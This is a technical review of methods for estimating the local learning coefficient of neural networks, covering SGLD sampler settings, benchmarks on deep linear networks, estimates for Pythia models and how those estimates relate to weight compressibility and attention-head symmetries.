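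This is half the effective dimension N(z). Ji and colleagues point out that it is also half of MacKay's effective number of well-determined parameters, with γ corresponding to his prior precision α. If the cutoff z is far below every nonzero eigenvalue, λ̂ is half the number of nonzero eigenvalues, which is the true λ for a quadratic loss. If z is far above them all, λ̂ is ½(nβ/γ) times the sum of the eigenvalues, so it measures total curvature rather than the number of nonzero eigenvalues.

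A model with three parameters and curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01 has no flat directions, so its true λ is 1.5. The table shows what a perfect sampler would return for this model at nβ = 30.

| γ | Cutoff γ/(nβ) | From curvature 100 | From curvature 1 | From curvature 0.01 | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.45 |

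Anyone who read the top row as the true coefficient would wrongly conclude that two of the three directions were degenerate. For a quadratic loss, only the ratio of nβ to γ matters, so raising nβ a hundredfold has the same effect as lowering γ a hundredfold. The idealised spectrum h₁/i with 150 million eigenvalues gives the same kind of underestimate on a larger scale. The true λ would be 75 million, but a perfect sampler would return about 48,000 at a cutoff of h₁/10⁴ and 2.5 million at h₁/10⁶.

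Like N(z), and unlike the LLC, the estimate changes with the units of the parameters.

Sampling can also detect directions in which the loss rises slowly, which the eigenvalues do not show. A direction in which the loss rises as u⁴ should add ¼ to λ̂, but the amount measured depends on the strength of the localization, γ. At nβ = 30, it adds about 0.21 when γ = 3 and only 0.001 when γ = 300, because stronger localization keeps the samples where u⁴ is negligible. With strong localization, λ̂ therefore gives little information beyond the spectrum.

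### The temperature in theory and in practice

Watanabe chose β = 1/log n because the average of nL_n over the draws is then close to the free energy. At inverse temperature β, this average is roughly nL_n(θ*) + λ/β. The free energy is the mean of this average over all β from 0 to 1, so the two must be equal at some β in that range. Since the free energy is roughly nL_n(θ*) + λ log n, they are equal when λ/β is about λ log n, which puts β near 1/log n.

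For estimating λ itself, the exact temperature matters less. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) restates a theorem by Watanabe that λ̂ is asymptotically unbiased at β = β₀/log n for any positive constant β₀. When β₀ = 1, the random error from using a finite dataset is of order √(λ/(2 log n)). For λ = 1,000 and a million samples, the error is about 6, which is too small to matter for large networks.

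In practice, researchers usually set nβ by hand because, according to Chen and Murfet (2025) in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, the sampler behaves better at temperatures other than the theoretical one. Meterez and colleagues trained their model on 3 billion tokens, for which the theoretical setting would make nβ about 140 million. SGLD becomes unstable if the step size s exceeds 4/(nβh₁ + γ), where h₁ is the largest eigenvalue, so a large nβ forces very short steps. Directions with curvature near the cutoff z settle at a rate proportional to sγ, so the number of steps a run needs is on the order of h₁/z.

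A lower nβ shortens the run by raising the cutoff, so SGLD behaves better but has lower resolution. The Lanczos algorithm needs only about √(h₁/z) matrix–vector products for the same resolution. To match the resolution that Meterez and colleagues got from 1,200 products, SGLD would need on the order of a million steps, although each step uses a minibatch and each of their products used 10 million tokens.

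The theorem also doesn't cover a fixed value such as nβ = 30. Holding nβ fixed as the dataset grows makes β fall as 1/n, much faster than 1/log n. The estimate then converges to a property of the landscape at one scale of loss, around λ̂/30, rather than to the LLC. In Bushnaq and colleagues' example, c²w² + w⁴, the exponent changes at a loss of around 10⁻⁸ when c = 0.01. Under weak localization, λ̂ is then close to ¼ when nβ is well below 10⁸, and approaches the true value of ½ only when nβ is well above it.

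Chen and Murfet describe this scale in terms of the text. They build a matrix of the probabilities that one string follows another and compute its singular value decomposition. Each component, or mode, is a pattern in the text. In the simplest case, a string x is always followed by y, and y never follows anything else. This pair forms its own mode, with a singular value equal to the square root of the frequency of x, so rare patterns have small singular values. Dropping the modes with small singular values and taking the closest distribution (in KL divergence) that the remaining modes can form gives an "effective" distribution that keeps only the main patterns.

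LLC estimates are provably insensitive to modes below a threshold, under assumptions about how weakly a model's gradients respond to small modes. The estimates then describe the geometry of the loss for the effective distribution, and the inverse temperature acts as a "resolution dial".

A rough calculation makes this plausible. Suppose x makes up one in a million tokens, and a change in the parameters lowers the probability the model gives y from nearly 1 to 1/50,000. The loss on those tokens rises by about 10.8, and the average loss by 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. At nβ = 30, this lowers the probability of drawing the changed parameters by only 0.03%, so the sampler moves in this direction almost as if the loss were flat. At nβ = 1 million, the changed parameters become about 50,000 times less likely.

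Chen and Murfet also use the result to explain why estimates can be reliable at a checkpoint that is not a strict minimum of the population loss. On their account, reliability depends on the checkpoint's position in the coarser landscape of the effective distribution. This explanation covers only deviations from a minimum that are too small to affect the sampler, and checkpoints from early in training usually deviate by much more.

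### Exact values for linear networks

Researchers can check a sampler only on models whose coefficient they can calculate, and the main examples are deep linear networks. These extend Watanabe's test case, a linear map built from two weight matrices, to any number of matrices. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their learning coefficients in 2024. For N square matrices of width w and a true map of rank r, it reduces to

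λ = r(2w − r)/2 + [(N+1)k² + a(N − a)]/(4N)

where k = w − r and a is the remainder when k is divided by N.

For width 3 and a true map of rank 1, k = 2. With two matrices, a = 0. The first part of the formula is 1 × 5/2 = 2.5 and the rest is 3 × 4/8 = 1.5, so λ = 4. This network has 18 parameters, and a regular model of that size would have λ = 9. With one matrix, the model is regular and has 9 parameters, so λ = 4.5. Three matrices have 27 parameters and ten have 90, but λ is still 4 in both cases.

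Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ among all the parameter settings that compute the true map, and other settings can have a higher one. If the first matrix in the two-matrix network is invertible, any small change to its nine entries can be offset by adjusting the second matrix, which keeps the map the same. This leaves nine flat directions and nine constrained ones, so λ is 4.5 there. Two sets of parameters that compute the same function can therefore differ in degeneracy, which makes λ interesting for studying how a network's computation is arranged.

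### Tests of the samplers

Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on randomly generated linear networks of six sizes, from about a thousand to 100 million parameters. The smallest had widths between 5 and 50, and the largest had up to 40 hidden layers and widths up to 3,000. They ran about 100 experiments at most sizes and 54 at the largest, and lost some runs because the sampler diverged. The estimates followed the theoretical values across the whole range, both at parameters that compute the true map exactly and at parameters found by training for 50,000 steps, which is closer to real use.

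Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that this comparison used Aoyagi's lowest value as the correct answer, although the LLC at a randomly generated parameter may be higher. Their benchmark uses points whose coefficient they know exactly, including "special" points, the most degenerate ones, in networks of up to about 100 million parameters, and "generic" points, which are usually less degenerate, in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. The networks used for generic points have to be small because finding the exact coefficient requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems.

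They compared five samplers, including plain SGLD and two versions that adapt the step size to each parameter, as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do. Every sampler gave estimates that were correct on average at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate, a significant share of its runs diverged. The two adaptive versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less between runs. They also ranked networks correctly more often, which matters most when comparing checkpoints.

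Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version because its failures are easy to see. When the step size is too large, its estimates are orders of magnitude above d/2, the largest possible value, and the recorded losses spike, whereas the Adam version deteriorates gradually. In a four-layer attention-only transformer, the RMSProp version gave consistent estimates for single attention heads over training, while plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates with no visible sign of error. There is no exact value to compare against for the transformer, so this test shows that the RMSProp estimates are stable but not that they are accurate.

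The errors also depended on how degenerate the point was. Plain SGLD underestimated λ at special points and was accurate at generic ones, while the adaptive versions overestimated it at generic points. A change in λ̂ during training could therefore partly reflect a change in the sampler's error.

No theorem explains why these samplers work. Proofs that SGLD converges generally assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows too fast for these proofs to apply. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a proof that the full-gradient version of the algorithm diverges in such cases. They suggest looking for local guarantees instead, since a practical run explores only a small region.

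Linear networks also leave out one kind of degeneracy. Their λ at any point is half the number of independent constraints there, so they have nothing like u⁴, where a single constraint contributes only ¼. This kind of degeneracy is also missing from the formula for networks with one hidden layer and squared activations in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026). For typical solutions of a network with K hidden units, d inputs and p outputs, λ is K(d + p − 1)/2, as long as the network is not too wide. This is half the parameter count after removing one parameter per hidden unit, because scaling up a unit's input weights can be offset by scaling down its output weights. With 14 inputs, 7 outputs and 10 hidden units, there are 210 parameters and λ is 100.

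There has been much less testing on directions in which the loss rises slowly, and it has used small examples such as the quartic one in *Dead Directions*. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, mention a new algorithm that computes the exact coefficient of any model with two parameters. This would allow more such tests, but only on tiny models.

When a model's true learning coefficient is unknown, Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates made with the same settings. They did this for ResNet18, an image classifier, choosing the sampler's settings once for each set of experiments. Training with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum led to lower estimates and better test accuracy. The researchers removed negative and divergent estimates by hand, and say these were too rare to change the curves. High learning rates hold curvature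 down, and at a fixed cutoff lower curvature alone reduces λ̂, so the result does not show that the networks with lower estimates were more degenerate in the strict sense.

### Chains that do not settle

A sequence of SGLD draws, called a chain, starts at the checkpoint and needs time to spread out. If the chain is too short or its steps are too small, the average loss is still rising when the run ends, and the estimate is usually too low. Lau and colleagues advise running the chain until the recorded loss is completely flat and keeping only the losses after that point, because even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate.

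A chain's trace may be flat even though the chain has hardly moved in some directions. In the runs on the largest linear networks, s was 2 × 10⁻⁸ and γ was 1, so the pull towards the checkpoint would have taken about 1/(sγ), or 50 million steps, to balance the noise in a flat direction, but the runs lasted only 50,000 steps. In that time the noise spreads a parameter by √(50,000s), about 0.03, while the localized posterior has a spread of 1. For a quadratic loss, such a run behaves roughly as if γ were 1,000, so the number of steps sets the cutoff rather than the stated γ. This did little harm in the linear networks, probably because their constrained directions are steep. It would do more harm in a language model with a long tail of small curvatures. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it a central open question what determines the region a chain effectively explores.

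Long steps cause the opposite error. For a quadratic direction with curvature h and negligible γ, a chain that has settled contributes

½ / (1 − snβh/4)

instead of ½. Cai tested this on the loss u² at nβ = 10,000. With a step that should give 0.556, the measured value was 0.555. The steepest directions are therefore overcounted while the flattest are undercounted, and the two errors can cancel. This may be part of the reason why every sampler in the benchmark was accurate at some step size.

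Lau and colleagues choose the step size using a test from the Metropolis-adjusted version of the algorithm, which accepts or rejects each step with a probability that reflects its numerical error. They compute the acceptance probability on about one step in twenty, without rejecting any steps, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower average means the steps should be shorter, although the instructions in their appendix are reversed. Larger models generally need shorter steps and therefore longer runs.

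### Minibatch noise

Minibatches add noise to the gradient, which makes the chain wander more than it should. The variance of this extra movement is proportional to s², where s is the step size, while the variance of the deliberate noise is proportional to s, so shorter steps or larger batches make the extra movement negligible.

Noise in the recorded losses averages out over a long run, but an error in the baseline L_n(θ*) does not, because the baseline enters the estimate only once. That error is multiplied by nβ, so an error of 0.01 shifts λ̂ by 0.3 at nβ = 30 and by about 720 at nβ = 72,000. Lau and colleagues therefore compute the baseline on the whole dataset.

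In 2019, Toru Imai proposed an estimator that doesn't need the baseline. The excess loss has variance λ/(nβ)², and subtracting a constant from the loss does not change its variance, so (nβ)² Var[L_n(θ)] also estimates λ. The two estimators differ at a finite cutoff. For a quadratic loss, the variance estimator squares each term h_i/(h_i + z), so in the example with three curvatures it gives 0.42 at γ = 300 and 0.92 at γ = 3, while the usual estimator gives 0.50 and 1.00.

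The variance version is very sensitive to minibatch noise, which adds to the variance and never averages out. To correct for this, Cai evaluates the loss on several independent minibatches at each draw, uses the scatter of these losses to estimate how much of the variance is noise, and subtracts that part. In a test on u² with artificial noise, the uncorrected variance gave 6.83 and the corrected one 0.58, compared with an exact value of 0.55 for that step size. The correction takes a lot of computation. In Cai's experiments on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, each step used 1,024 images for the gradient and 32,768 for the evaluations.

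### Checkpoints that are not minima

If training has not reached a minimum, the sampler can find points with lower loss than the checkpoint, which can make λ̂ negative. Cai works out the extreme case of a loss with constant gradient g and no curvature. The usual estimator then gives −(nβ)²|g|²/γ, which is −3 for a gradient of length 1 at nβ = 30 and γ = 300. Along a direction with curvature well above the cutoff, the slope lowers the estimate by nβ times how much the loss can still fall in that direction.

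Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a larger γ. These keep the chain from moving downhill but also from exploring, and a large γ can outweigh the loss entirely. Using the lowest loss seen during the run as the baseline is no better when the losses are noisy. In Cai's test on u², where λ is ½, this gave an estimate of 11.0, because the lowest of many noisy values is far too low a baseline.

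Cai compared the alternatives on five small networks trained on MNIST for 100 epochs, with five sampling runs per checkpoint at nβ = 10,000. The table gives averages over the five networks.

| Estimator | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss minus the checkpoint's loss | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Average loss minus the lowest loss in the run | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Average loss minus the lowest loss in the run at epoch 100 | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
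| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, corrected for minibatch noise | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

At epoch 1, the estimate was −3,161 because the draws had an average loss 0.32 below the checkpoint's loss of 0.79. The sampler was in effect training the network further. The usual estimate first became positive at epoch 9.

The choice of estimator also changes how training appears to progress. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected variance fell in all five networks, while the corrected variance rose in all five. Minibatch noise made up 55.1% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 1, 77.5% at epoch 40 and 59.2% at epoch 100, and this changing share hid the rise. A researcher using the uncorrected variance to look for turning points in development would therefore miss this one.

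That turning point may not reflect a change in degeneracy. The variance estimator needs no baseline, but the slope of the loss still affects it. For a loss with constant gradient g, it returns +(nβ)²|g|²/γ. When Cai subtracted the part of the loss that varied linearly with the parameters, the late rise remained in only two of the five networks. The size of the estimate also depends strongly on localization. At epoch 40, the corrected variance rose from 65 to 840 as the allowed radius increased eightfold. Cai therefore treats the result as a diagnostic at a stated scale, not as an estimate of the LLC.

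Another way to avoid the baseline is to sample at several temperatures. The average loss should be L(θ*) + λ/(nβ), so plotting it against 1/(nβ) should give a line with slope λ. Ferry and colleagues warn that with a finite dataset the plot may not be straight, especially for deep models, so the slope depends on the temperatures chosen. They reduce this dependence by fitting a quadratic curve. Ji and colleagues avoid negative estimates by replacing the loss with the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions.

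## Estimates of the local learning coefficient in models up to 6.9 billion parameters

Researchers can check the sampler against exact learning coefficients for deep linear networks, but not for large transformers. In October 2025, Urdshals and colleagues estimated the coefficient for nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and checked the estimates indirectly by testing whether checkpoints with higher estimates are harder to compress.

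### Settings and values

All Pythia models were trained on the same text, the Pile, in the same order. Urdshals and colleagues used checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They left out the remaining steps up to 143,000, more than a third of training, because the original runs appear to have become unstable. They also folded each layer's normalisation weights into the next matrix. This does not affect the model's predictions, but it changes the units of some parameters, and λ̂ depends on those units.

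The sampler was SGLD with an RMSProp-style preconditioner, and every model used an inverse temperature nβ of 30 and a localization γ of 300. Each estimate used four chains, with 200 steps for models below a billion parameters and 100 steps for the others. Each step used 32 passages of 2,048 tokens. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a single H200 GPU and about 26 million tokens of sampling. By comparison, Meterez and colleagues needed 12 billion tokens for one deep spectrum of a model forty times smaller.

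The estimates rise smoothly during training, except in the three smallest models, and are "on the order of hundreds" for models with millions to billions of parameters. The largest possible value is half the number of parameters (d/2), which is 7 million for the smallest model and 3.45 billion for the largest. An estimate of 300 for the largest model would be less than a ten-millionth of its maximum. Taken literally, it would make that model as complex as a regular model with 600 parameters.

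Urdshals and colleagues consider these estimates of the local learning coefficient unrealistic and list this among the method's unsolved problems. The only temperature with a theoretical justification did not give stable estimates in their settings, and they don't fully understand how the choice of temperature affects the result. They therefore compare only checkpoints of the same model under the same settings, hypothesizing that any distortion is similar throughout training.

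### Why the estimates come out in the hundreds

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that the temperature largely determines the size of the estimates. The estimate λ̂ is nβ times the average rise in loss, so a value of 100 at nβ = 30 means that the draws' average loss is 3.3 higher than the checkpoint's. Urdshals and colleagues define the loss as cross-entropy per token, so this rise is 3.3 nats (natural-logarithm units of information) per token. They use the same loss in their compression tests, where they treat a rise of 0.5 as tolerable.

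A rise of 3.3 nats in loss divides the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by 28. An estimate of 300 would mean a rise of 10 nats, which divides that probability by 22,000. For comparison, a model that spread its probability evenly over Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. The draws are therefore badly damaged models, far outside the low-loss region that the volume law describes.

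This also limits how large the estimate can be. A model with ruined weights usually has a loss close to that of uniform guessing, although the loss can be higher if the model is confidently wrong. At nβ = 30, a rise of 10.8 nats gives an estimate of about 325. For the estimate to reach 3.45 billion, the maximum for the largest model, the draws would need an average loss of 115 million nats per token. Two models with true coefficients of a million and a billion could therefore both have estimates in the hundreds. If the largest model's true coefficient were a tenth of its maximum, nβ would have to be about 3.5 billion to keep the average rise to 0.1 nats.

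The low values are therefore not evidence that Pythia models are almost completely degenerate.

### How far the chains travel

A second calculation, also not in the paper, estimates how close a chain gets to the full spread that the localization allows. With γ = 300, the draws along a flat direction should eventually have a variance of 1/300, or a standard deviation of 0.058. After k plain SGLD steps of size s, the variance reaches a fraction 1 − exp(−sγk) of that value. The table applies this formula to the reported settings.

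| Pythia models | d/2 | Step size | Steps | Share of the variance reached by plain SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 7 million | 10⁻³ | 200 | 100% |
| 31M, 70M | 16 and 35 million | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 100% |
| 160M, 410M | 80 and 205 million | 10⁻⁴ | 200 | 99.8% |
| 1B, 1.4B | 500 and 700 million | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 59% |
| 2.8B | 1.4 billion | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 26% |
| 6.9B | 3.45 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 9% |

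For the largest model, plain SGLD would stop at 9% of the permitted variance, or 29% of the permitted standard deviation. The number of steps would then matter more than γ, as in the runs on the largest linear networks. Because the step size falls as models grow, the same γ would also have different effects in models of different sizes, so comparing their estimates would be unsafe.

The preconditioner changes these figures by an unknown amount. It multiplies each parameter's step size by a factor of roughly 1/(a + r), where r is the typical size of that parameter's gradient and a is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Parameters with a larger factor spread out faster. A factor of 10 would raise the share for the largest model from 9% to 59%, and a factor of 100 would raise it to almost 100%. Gradients of single weights in a large model are tiny, so the constant a probably determines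 the factor for most of them, and Urdshals and colleagues don't report its value. The preconditioner doesn't affect the rise of 3.3 nats, which follows directly from the estimate.

Even the permitted spread is large compared with the weights. Ji and colleagues saw the weights of Pythia-1B move by about three times their typical size in runs where each parameter moved by only about 0.04. By the formula above, each parameter would move slightly more, 0.044 in total, in a plain run with the settings that Urdshals and colleagues used for this model.

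### Whole-model estimates from 2026

Ji and colleagues measured how such movements affect the model. They included the whole model, at all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B. Their results are not a replication of the Pythia estimates, because they used only text made of nested brackets, scored only the predictions of closing brackets, and used a sampler without preconditioning.

In the main set of runs, nβ was 1.77 and the localization for the whole model was 0.1. At the final checkpoint, the loss on closing brackets rose during sampling from 1.38 nats to 10.56, close to the 10.8 of uniform guessing. When Ji and colleagues removed the loss gradient from the sampler, leaving only random noise and a weak pull towards the checkpoint, the loss rose to 11.59. The gradient made some difference, but most of the increase came from noise.

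If the perturbed model always ended up with about the same high loss, the estimate would be nβ times the difference between that loss and the checkpoint's own, and it would rise during training simply because the checkpoint's loss falls. This is consistent with the whole-model estimate's correlation of −0.99 with the checkpoint's loss over all 154 checkpoints. The explanation is much weaker from step 2,000 onwards, where a constant perturbed loss accounts for only 18% of the estimate's variation in one version of the task and 49% in another.

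Urdshals and colleagues begin at step 2,000, so the early improvement that dominates this correlation cannot explain their rising curves, though a smaller effect of the same kind may contribute. If training lowered the checkpoint's loss by one nat and the perturbed model's loss stayed the same, the estimate would rise by 30 at nβ = 30.

More conventional settings failed in the opposite way. Ji and colleagues repeated the test with a localization of γ = 100 and inverse temperatures of 636 and 1,700, on five components and the whole model at four checkpoints. The sampler in effect fine-tuned the model on the bracket text, so the average loss fell below the checkpoint's and the estimate was negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 cases. Keeping the chain within 5% of the typical weight size would take a γ of about 700,000, at which the loss would have almost no influence on the draws. They conclude that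 one has to impose the allowed region on the draws directly, because tuning the chain does not keep the draws inside it. Their evidence comes from one model and an artificial task, and a preconditioned chain on ordinary text may behave better.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026), a study of reward models, sampled parameters from the same kind of localized posterior around a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, with a step size of 10⁻⁷. It used the samples to calculate susceptibilities rather than the learning coefficient. Susceptibilities measure how averages over the samples respond to small changes in the data.

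### From message length to bits per weight

The size of the estimates means little, so their usefulness depends on whether changes in them track a real property of the model. Urdshals and colleagues chose compressibility as the property to compare against because theory links λ to the number of bits needed to write a model down.

The link comes from minimum description length, the principle that the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest message from which a receiver could recover the data. In a two-part code, the sender transmits a model, whose architecture the receiver already knows, and then the data encoded with that model. A sample to which the model assigns probability p has an encoded length of −log p, which is also its loss.

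Transmitting real-valued parameters exactly would take an infinite message, so the two parties agree on a finite list of models such that every possible model lies within a KL divergence ε of some entry. An entry gets a short code if many parameter settings come close to it. If those settings fill a share V(ε) of the parameter space, the code has length log(1/V(ε)), or about λ log(1/ε) by the volume law. Using an approximate model adds roughly nε to the cost of encoding n samples. The total extra cost is

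λ log(1/ε) + nε

which is lowest at ε = λ/n. With a coarser list the data would cost too much, and with a finer one the sender would pay for distinctions that n samples cannot support. At the best tolerance the cost grows as λ log n. Urdshals and colleagues prove that a code exists whose excess length over the ideal code is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded term, which matches the complexity term in Watanabe's free energy.

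The proof assumes that the model can represent the true distribution exactly and that the samples are independent. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language. They suggest treating each full context window as one sample, which is reasonable for pre-training but does not extend to capabilities gained from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

The step from this theorem to practical compression is less formal. Suppose one rounds every weight to a grid with spacing h. Each grid cell has volume h^d, and the rounded model should still have a loss within ε of the original. As a substitute for requiring the whole cell to lie in the low-loss region, Urdshals and colleagues require only that its volume be no larger than the region's, so h^d is at most about ε^λ. The number of grid points per weight is proportional to 1/h, which gives

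bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

A regular model needs ½ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight for a tolerance of ε, so a tolerance four times stricter requires one more bit per weight. A more degenerate model needs fewer bits.

A grid cell can have a small enough volume and still not fit inside the region where the loss is within tolerance. For the loss (u+v)², with ε = 10⁻⁴, the volume condition allows a spacing of about 0.1. But rounding can shift u and v by 0.05 each in the same direction, which raises the loss to 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. The spacing must be 0.01 to stay within the tolerance, which is close to the spacing required for the regular loss u² + v², even though λ is only half as large. A square grid with the same spacing for every weight cannot take advantage of the flat diagonal, as an ideal code could.

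### Rounding the weights of Pythia

The main experiment used quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision:

1. Choose an even number of intervals n_q and a range from −m to m.
2. Replace any weight outside the range with the nearest end of the range.
3. Round every weight to the nearest multiple of m/(n_q/2 − 1), which leaves n_q − 1 possible values.
4. Search for the m that gives the rounded model the lowest loss.
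5. Find the smallest n_q at which the loss rises by no more than 0.5 nats per token.

With n_q = 16, for example, a weight can take 15 values and needs 4 bits. Urdshals and colleagues call the result of the last step the critical n_q. They chose a tolerance of 0.5 because the loss starts to climb steeply around that point. Other tolerances gave similar curves.

For each model, the critical number of intervals, n_q, rose linearly with the estimate λ̂ over much of training, with an R² of 0.98 or more. The fits use only selected ranges of checkpoints, and other checkpoints are plotted but excluded. The checkpoint at step 90,000 is missing for the 14-million and 70-million-parameter models because the quantization procedure failed on it.

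The formula makes the number of bits, log₂ n_q, proportional to λ, so the number of intervals, n_q, should rise exponentially with λ. Urdshals and colleagues describe the linear relation as holding for the critical n_q in one place and for compressibility in bits in another. The two are hard to tell apart over a short range, so a high R² does not confirm the formula. A straight line has an R² of 0.99 when fitted to an exponential curve that doubles over the range, and above 0.99 when fitted to a square-root curve over a doubling of λ̂.

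The sizes do not match either. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so an estimate of 300 would imply that the 6.9-billion-parameter model fits into 300 bits, or about 38 bytes. The formula leaves out the constant c of the volume law, which can add several bits per weight, so it should be judged on changes in size rather than totals. But going from 16 intervals to 18 takes another 0.17 bits per weight, which for the largest model would require λ to rise by about 1.2 billion. A rise of a few hundred is millions of times too small.

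A simpler explanation could be that the critical n_q and λ̂ both rise because the loss becomes more sharply curved, with no change in degeneracy. Rounding to a spacing Δ gives each weight an error with variance Δ²/12. If the errors are independent and the loss is roughly quadratic, the loss rises by Δ²/24 times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so the critical n_q grows as the square root of that sum, whatever λ is. The estimate λ̂ depends on the same sum when most eigenvalues are below its cutoff, γ/(nβ), which is 10 here. This explanation is also incomplete, because draws with a loss several nats above the checkpoint's are well outside the range where a quadratic approximation holds.

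### Factorization, noise and pruning

The other compression methods gave weaker results. The simplest was quantization with m set to the largest weight rather than tuned. The critical n_q still increased with λ̂, but the linear fits were worse.

Urdshals and colleagues factorized weight matrices in some of the middle layers, replacing each with a product of smaller matrices by dropping the smallest singular values. For example, keeping 256 of the 1,024 singular values of a square matrix halves its parameter count. They measured the smallest share of the model's parameters that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. This share mostly increased with λ̂, but in the 6.9-billion-parameter model it levelled off late in training while λ̂ kept rising. Urdshals and colleagues point out that this model's loss starts to climb steeply only after rising by 1 to 1.5 nats, so the tolerance of 0.5 may not suit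 it. The test can reveal little about the smallest models, because most of their parameters are in the input and output layers, which they did not factorize.

They also added random noise to the weights. When the noise was proportional to each weight, checkpoints with higher estimates mostly tolerated less of it, as the theory predicts. When the noise had the same size for every weight, the relation was more complicated, probably because the weights change in size during training.

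Adding noise of equal size to every parameter is the compression test most like SGLD, whose noise is also equal apart from the preconditioner's adjustments. If λ̂ measured the geometry around a checkpoint in those units, it should track tolerance of this noise most closely. Instead, it agreed better with tolerance of quantization and proportional noise, both of which scale with the weights. The complicated relation between λ̂ and tolerance of equal noise also counts against the simplest curvature explanation, which predicts that this tolerance falls steadily as λ̂ rises.

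In the pruning experiment, attention heads were removed at random and the model was retrained for 1,000 steps at a tenth of the original learning rate. The resulting curves were too irregular to compare with the estimated local learning coefficient, λ̂.

### What the correlation supports

Urdshals and colleagues regard the compression results as an independent check that the estimates capture something meaningful about the complexity of models of this size. The main difficulty is that λ̂ and the critical n_q both rise during training, and almost any quantity that rises steadily during training would correlate strongly with the critical n_q. The curves look similar when they plot the critical n_q against the training step instead of λ̂, which they say is expected because λ̂ increases with the step. Xu Ouyang and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that low-bit quantization favours undertrained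 models.

Showing that λ̂ adds information would require removing the shared trend, for example by testing whether a checkpoint with an unusually high estimate for its step is also unusually hard to compress. Urdshals and colleagues do not report such a test. At step 90,000, the 14-million-parameter model had a very large estimate, which they attribute to unstable training, and the quantization procedure failed on the same checkpoint, which was excluded. This suggests that the two measures might be related beyond the ordinary effect of longer training, but a single damaged checkpoint is little evidence, and a sharp rise in curvature could produce both results.

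Comparing models of different sizes at the same step would also remove the trend, but the estimates aren't suited to it. If λ̂ is in the hundreds for every model, λ̂/d is about 500 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, and so would be the number of bits per weight given by the leading term of the formula. A better experiment would train one architecture several times with different learning rates or batch sizes and compare checkpoints with equal loss. Lau and colleagues varied the training settings this way for an image classifier, but compared the estimates with test accuracy rather than compressibility.

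The work was partly meant to find how far a model's capabilities could be compressed, which affects how hard its weights are to steal. The present estimates cannot establish that limit because it would depend on the size of λ, and the Pythia experiments support, at most, λ̂'s ranking of checkpoints of the same model.

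## Exactly flat directions or a long tail of small curvature

Urdshals and colleagues write that degeneracy, "not the curvature as determined by the Hessian", makes the leading contribution to how far a model can be compressed. In a regular model, the leading term of the complexity is always (d/2) log n, and differences in curvature affect only the smaller terms. In a singular model, the leading term can differ from one minimum to another.

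This claim holds for a large language model only if the model has enough exactly flat or slowly rising directions to matter, the checkpoint is at or near a minimum, and there is enough data for the leading term to outweigh the others. If the degeneracy comes from directions along which the loss grows like u⁴, which eigenvalues don't capture, terms beyond the quadratic should also have a measurable effect at the scales researchers probe. A long tail of small positive eigenvalues can look like degeneracy in any experiment of limited resolution, so each condition needs its own test.

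### Flat directions that the architecture guarantees

Pythia-1B has 128 attention heads, eight in each of 16 layers. Its internal state has 2,048 dimensions, so each head has a width of 256. Ji and colleagues report 2,097,920 parameters per head, which confirms this width because it equals the number of parameters in four 2,048-by-256 matrices and three bias vectors of length 256. The symmetry between the value and output matrices gives each head 256², or 65,536, exactly flat directions.

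The query and key matrices have a similar symmetry, which position encoding partly breaks. An attention head computes where to attend by taking dot products between a query vector q at one position and key vectors k at other positions. If these vectors were not changed before the dot product, multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix A and the key matrix by the inverse of A's transpose would leave every dot product the same.

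Pythia, like many recent models, uses rotary position encoding, which groups the coordinates of q and k into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position in the text, at a different rate for each pair. The dot product becomes qᵀRk, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two positions. The change of matrices now preserves the dot product at every distance only if A commutes with all of these rotations. This leaves two free numbers for each pair, a scaling factor and a rotation angle.

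Pythia rotates only 64 of the 256 coordinates. These form 32 pairs and provide 64 flat directions. The 192 unrotated coordinates keep their full symmetry, which provides another 192², or 36,864, flat directions.

| Symmetry | Flat directions per head | In all 128 heads | Share of Pythia-1B's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value and output matrices | 65,536 | 8,388,608 | 0.83% |
| Query and key matrices, as in Pythia | 36,928 | 4,726,784 | 0.47% |
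| Query and key matrices, if no coordinates rotated | 65,536 | 8,388,608 | 0.83% |
| Query and key matrices, if all coordinates rotated | 256 | 32,768 | 0.003% |

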